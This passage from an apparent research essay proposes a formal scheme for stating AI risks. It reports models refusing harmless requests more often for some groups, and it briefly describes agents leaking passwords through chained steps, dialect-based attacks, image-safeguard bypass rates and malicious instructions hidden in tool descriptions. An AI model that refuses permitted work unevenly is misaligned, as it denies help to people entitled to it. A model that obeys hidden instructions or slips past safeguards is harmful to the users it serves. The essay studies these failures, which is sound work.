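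The main difficulty is getting enough data, because a test that finds 1,000 failures has, on average, fewer than one per combination. In practice, a tester can estimate how often each of the 32 labels occurs and then study the few combinations she has reason to suspect.

### An abstention that was right

The right dose is on the list, but the assistant has only a 70% chance of choosing it, so it abstains. The loss is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a right one. With these losses, Chow's rule requires 91% confidence to answer, so the abstention is justified.

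| Over ten such questions, on average | Abstain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision errors | 10 | 0 |
| Composite errors | 7 | 3 |
| Total cost | 7 | 30 |

Answering scores better under both of Shen and Kejriwal's types, although its loss is more than four times as high. In the candidate formalism, the analyst can replace the loss without changing the rest of the statement.

The example also shows why the aggregation rule matters. Seven of the ten abstentions withhold a right answer, and each of those is a loss. They are still justified, because the system had no information that separated those seven from the other three. An analyst therefore can't tell from a single abstention whether it was justified, and has to look at how the system performs on similar questions. If it was justified, the remedy is to improve the model's knowledge of doses, since the decision rule worked correctly.

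### A group refused more often

Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of questions from one group and 30% from another, and correctly answers 90% of the rest for both groups. A tester who scores only the answers will find no difference between the groups, even though the first gets right answers to 81% of its questions and the second to only 63%.

This happens in real audits. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or working together. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts were about what action to take, for example on housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

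Audits of bias often discard refusals before scoring. Kashif and colleagues included them and applied seven scoring methods, but none identified the disparity in how often the model refused for different groups. One method counts words from a list of biased terms. Without refusals, replies about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high as replies about Americans. With refusals, the ratio fell to 1.95 because polite refusals contain few of the listed words. Counting refusals therefore made the model appear to treat North Koreans better, although it refused more often for them. Another word list gave a higher ratio with refusals, but only because it contains "can", which the program found in "I can't".

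All seven methods score one reply at a time. The disparity is a difference between two sets of replies, so a better judge of single replies wouldn't find it. The candidate formalism counts refusals as actions, and its aggregation rule can compare groups, but the tester still has to recognise a refusal. An early version of Kashif and colleagues' filter missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe, which made the second ratio 1.15 instead of 1.76.

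A refusal gap doesn't by itself show which group is worse off. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted each of 41 groups into 800 templates for hateful requests. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French. The models should refuse all of these requests, so the gap harms the groups for which they refuse less often.

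For harmless requests, the harm comes from refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) added sociodemographic personas to prompts. With a Black persona, some models never refused a legitimate task, while others refused 40% of the time. An analyst therefore has to specify the kind of request and who bears the loss. That person might be the target of abuse, the subject of a harmless question, or a user who can't get help.

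### Harmless steps that do damage together

*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines this problem for AI agents. An agent takes a series of actions, each safe in its immediate context, that together break a safety rule. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but if the document contains passwords, reading it and then sending an email can leak them.

A tester who scored each step separately and added up the scores would get zero. The candidate formalism avoids this because *a* is the whole series of actions, and the loss depends on what the series leads to.

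Whether the individual steps count as harmless depends on how much history the "immediate context" includes. If a monitor tracks whether the agent has read any passwords, it can treat the email as an unsafe step. Tracking this history also makes testing more practical. An agent with 20 tools can take ten steps in 20¹⁰ ways, about ten trillion, which is too many to test. But a tester can check what the agent does once it has both a secret and a way to send it out.

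The steps may also belong to different systems. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. For example, if one agent can only read passwords and the other can only send emails, they can leak a password only by working together. This is possible because the leak requires both abilities at once. If each ability required only one other, any route to the leak would start from something one agent could already do, and that agent could follow the route alone.

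The proof shows that checking the parts can't guarantee that the whole is safe, so S in a risk statement has to include both agents, even if different companies run them. The proof gives no estimate of how often the whole will fail.

### An attack that works only on unfamiliar input

Suppose a model's safety training covered standard English well and a minority dialect badly. The table gives invented rates of harmful replies.

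| | Ordinary requests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 1% | 1% |
| Minority dialect | 1% | 40% |

A tester who attacks the model in standard English will miss the failure, as will one who tries ordinary requests in the dialect, so separate scores for adversarial robustness and distribution shift would both look good. The failure appears only if the tester changes P and c together.

Such failures are plausible because safety training often fails to generalise to novel or obfuscated inputs, as Khorramrouz and Levy note. When Xu and colleagues tested an image model with a safeguard, forbidden content appeared in 11% of images from standard attack prompts and 19% of images from obfuscated ones.

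With this notation, the analyst must also specify who introduced the unfamiliar input. If attackers can translate their requests into the dialect, the translations belong to A(x), and the attackers succeed 40% of the time. If they can only tamper with documents the hospital already has, and 5% of those are in the dialect, they succeed in 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3% of attempts. Better training on the dialect would help in both situations, but it's much more urgent in the first.

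### Three recent partial formalisms

Three frameworks from autumn 2026 include some of the nine parts.

Xu and colleagues' framework is for image models. They define a "Concept Risk Operator",

R⁽ᵗ⁾(k, m, χ; D, π),

which is the probability that an image contains concept k, such as nudity or a copyrighted style. The model is m, the input channel is χ, the distribution of inputs is D, and π is the safeguard, if there is one. The event type t distinguishes ordinary reproduction of a concept from getting round a safeguard.

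The results depended heavily on the channel through which users specified a concept, either a text description or a learned embedding (a list of numbers that represents the concept). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, sensitive concepts appeared in 32% of images from text prompts and 58% of images from embeddings. With a safeguard, the figures were 14% and 29%, so a test that used only text would have understated the remaining rate by about half. But the operator gives every event the same weight, so a slight resemblance to an artist's style counts as much as an image that seriously harms someone.

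Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run the same prompt many times and record how often each reply occurs. If the loss from each reply is known, they can then calculate an expected loss. They also change the prompt, for example by adding facts about the user, and measure how much the frequencies change. When they asked a Gemini model for the best album ever, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs. When the prompt said the user was American, it chose *Abbey Road* in 64%. This difference leaves nobody worse off, and they sensibly separate bias, which they define as any such difference, from discrimination, where the result is unfavourable to a group.

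Their other experiment shows that whether a reply counts as correct can depend on how an outcome is defined. The prompt included rules under which a borrower was a medium risk. In some replies to one version of the prompt, the model first wrote "High risk" and then corrected itself. If a tester counts the final classification, every reply to that version was right, but an automated system that reads only the first line would reject some borrowers.

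Each run starts with no memory of the others, so the method doesn't cover damage that builds up over a long conversation. Like any small test, it can also miss rare failures.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm and aim to track it while a system is in use. They split it into three sources,

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model),

and infer each from the system's observed behaviour. In their example, an assistant tells a clinician that two drugs need no special monitoring. The monitoring program had given such an overconfident reply a 4% chance. It puts the probability of a data problem at 0.977, far above the limit of 0.3, and requires the assistant to find two approved sources that agree.

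These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and Banerjee and Raju haven't tested the method on a real system. They acknowledge that the split is only a working approximation and that someone else has to specify the loss. A sum also fits badly when a harm needs two sources at once, such as a bad document and a model that relies on it.

| Part | Xu and colleagues | Garcia-Lorite and Merino | Banerjee and Raju |
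|---|---|---|---|
| System | Model, channel and safeguard | Model, prompt and settings | Data, hardware and model |
| Situations | Several sets of prompts | One task and its variations | Whatever arrives in use |
| Who chooses the inputs | Partly, through attack prompts | Partly, through stress tests | Not included |
| Actions | One image | One reply | A continuing series |
| Outcome | Whether the concept appears | The category of the reply | Any |
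| Loss | 1 for each event | A cost for each reply, if known | Any, from outside |
| Who bears the loss | Not included | Partly, through the user's group | Not included |
| Comparison case | Another model, channel or safeguard | The original prompt, or no control | Expected behaviour |
| Aggregation rule | Frequency | Frequency or average cost | Average |

The frameworks are weakest at specifying who chooses the inputs and who bears the loss. Banerjee and Raju recognise that the same behaviour can harm some groups more than others, but they don't break their estimates down by group. Their framework is the only one that covers a series of actions, and also the only one without experiments.

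### Whose values the loss contains

A loss function turns a moral judgement into a number, which then looks like a technical setting. Someone has to decide how many wasted hours are as bad as an injury, and whether unequal refusals are a loss at all. The people who build the test usually make these decisions, rather than the people who bear the losses. Some harms may have no number that most people would accept. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, count an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" as an intolerable risk if it is severe, but some people may have campaigned for a change that others hate.

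People can see the same failure very differently. When a model makes things up, its developer may worry about the brand. A company that builds on the model may worry that it can't see the training data, and a user may come to rely on false answers. News organisations may worry that the public will stop trusting any source.

Leaving out the loss function wouldn't remove these judgements, since a plain error rate treats every error as equally bad, whoever it harms. With the candidate formalism, the four parties would write statements with different values of ℓ and j, so readers could at least see where they disagree. But the formalism can't determine whose loss function a regulator should use. That is a political question, and precise notation might make that easier to overlook.

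### Harms with no track record

Nobody has data on how often a language model will help someone build a new kind of weapon. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. A formalism that requires every quantity to be estimable seems either to exclude the worst risks or to encourage people to make up probabilities. Made-up probabilities are especially dangerous for these risks because the analyst multiplies them by an enormous loss.

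A range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose the probability of a harm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the loss is 1,000. The expected loss is then between 0.1 and 10. If expected loss is what matters, a safeguard that prevents the harm is worth having if it costs 0.05 but not if it costs 20. If it costs 1, the decision depends on where in the range the probability lies. The analyst could then use the worst case as the aggregation rule, or add a margin of safety, as Raman and colleagues recommend.

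This answers only part of the objection, since the ends of the range are also guesses. For some harms, the probability should be entered as "unknown". In such cases developers often measure a model's capabilities instead of risk, which Raman and colleagues accept as an imperfect proxy. The candidate formalism can record that a number measures capability rather than risk, but it can't supply the missing probability.

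### Categories that go out of date

A detailed formalism could become obsolete before people agree on it. According to Garcia-Lorite and Merino, SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance on model risk in finance, excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. Raman and colleagues had a similar problem with their own categories. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities, while the February 2025 version also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

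Facets help keep a taxonomy up to date because their values go out of date faster than the facets themselves. One of *AgentDoG*'s risk sources is malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description, which made little sense before models used tools. An analyst can add it as a new value for "source" without reclassifying any old cases.

Sometimes, however, a variable is missing from the definitions themselves. Shen and Kejriwal's don't include a series of actions, so an analyst can't recover that information from scores based on them. Remedies also change, and two failures that developers now fix in the same way may later need different fixes. Categories based on remedies therefore need regular revision, which requires keeping the original records and not just the totals.

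### Whether anyone needs a universal scheme

Raman and colleagues compiled existing taxonomies of AI harms and tried to reconcile their inconsistencies, but "abandoned the search for an elusive universal taxonomy". They came to see the differences as useful, because countries, cultures and organisations have different attitudes to risk. People who make a decision see a risk to weigh, while those who have to live with the result see a danger. A single scheme would probably reflect the view of whoever wrote it. For instance, developers' safety frameworks divide risks into levels, and Raman and colleagues think risks become intolerable well before the highest level.

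They also worked without a universal scheme. They chose eight categories, including cyber attacks, deception and discrimination, acknowledged that these overlap, and recommended thresholds for them. This is good evidence that people can do useful work on risk without a complete theory.

But their objection applies mainly to a universal list of categories. The candidate formalism specifies the questions an analyst must answer but lets her choose the categories. A developer and a patients' group could keep separate lists and still find out whether two entries concern the same system, situations and losses. Raman and colleagues acknowledge "immense benefits" from a standard taxonomy, mainly because it would make assessments easier to compare. They want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. This is close to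 the first section's requirement for a formal taxonomy, but it applies to individual thresholds.

The remaining objection is that stating nine parts for every risk is a lot of work, and many people would do it badly. A hospital choosing between two assistants for the same ward can ignore most of them, since the situations, the patients and the comparison case are the same for both. It needs error rates, severities and perhaps a breakdown by language. But a regulator may receive one hundred test reports from different developers. If one report gives a risk of 2% and another gives 5%, she can't tell which system is safer, or whether the two numbers measure the same thing, unless both developers have stated all nine parts.
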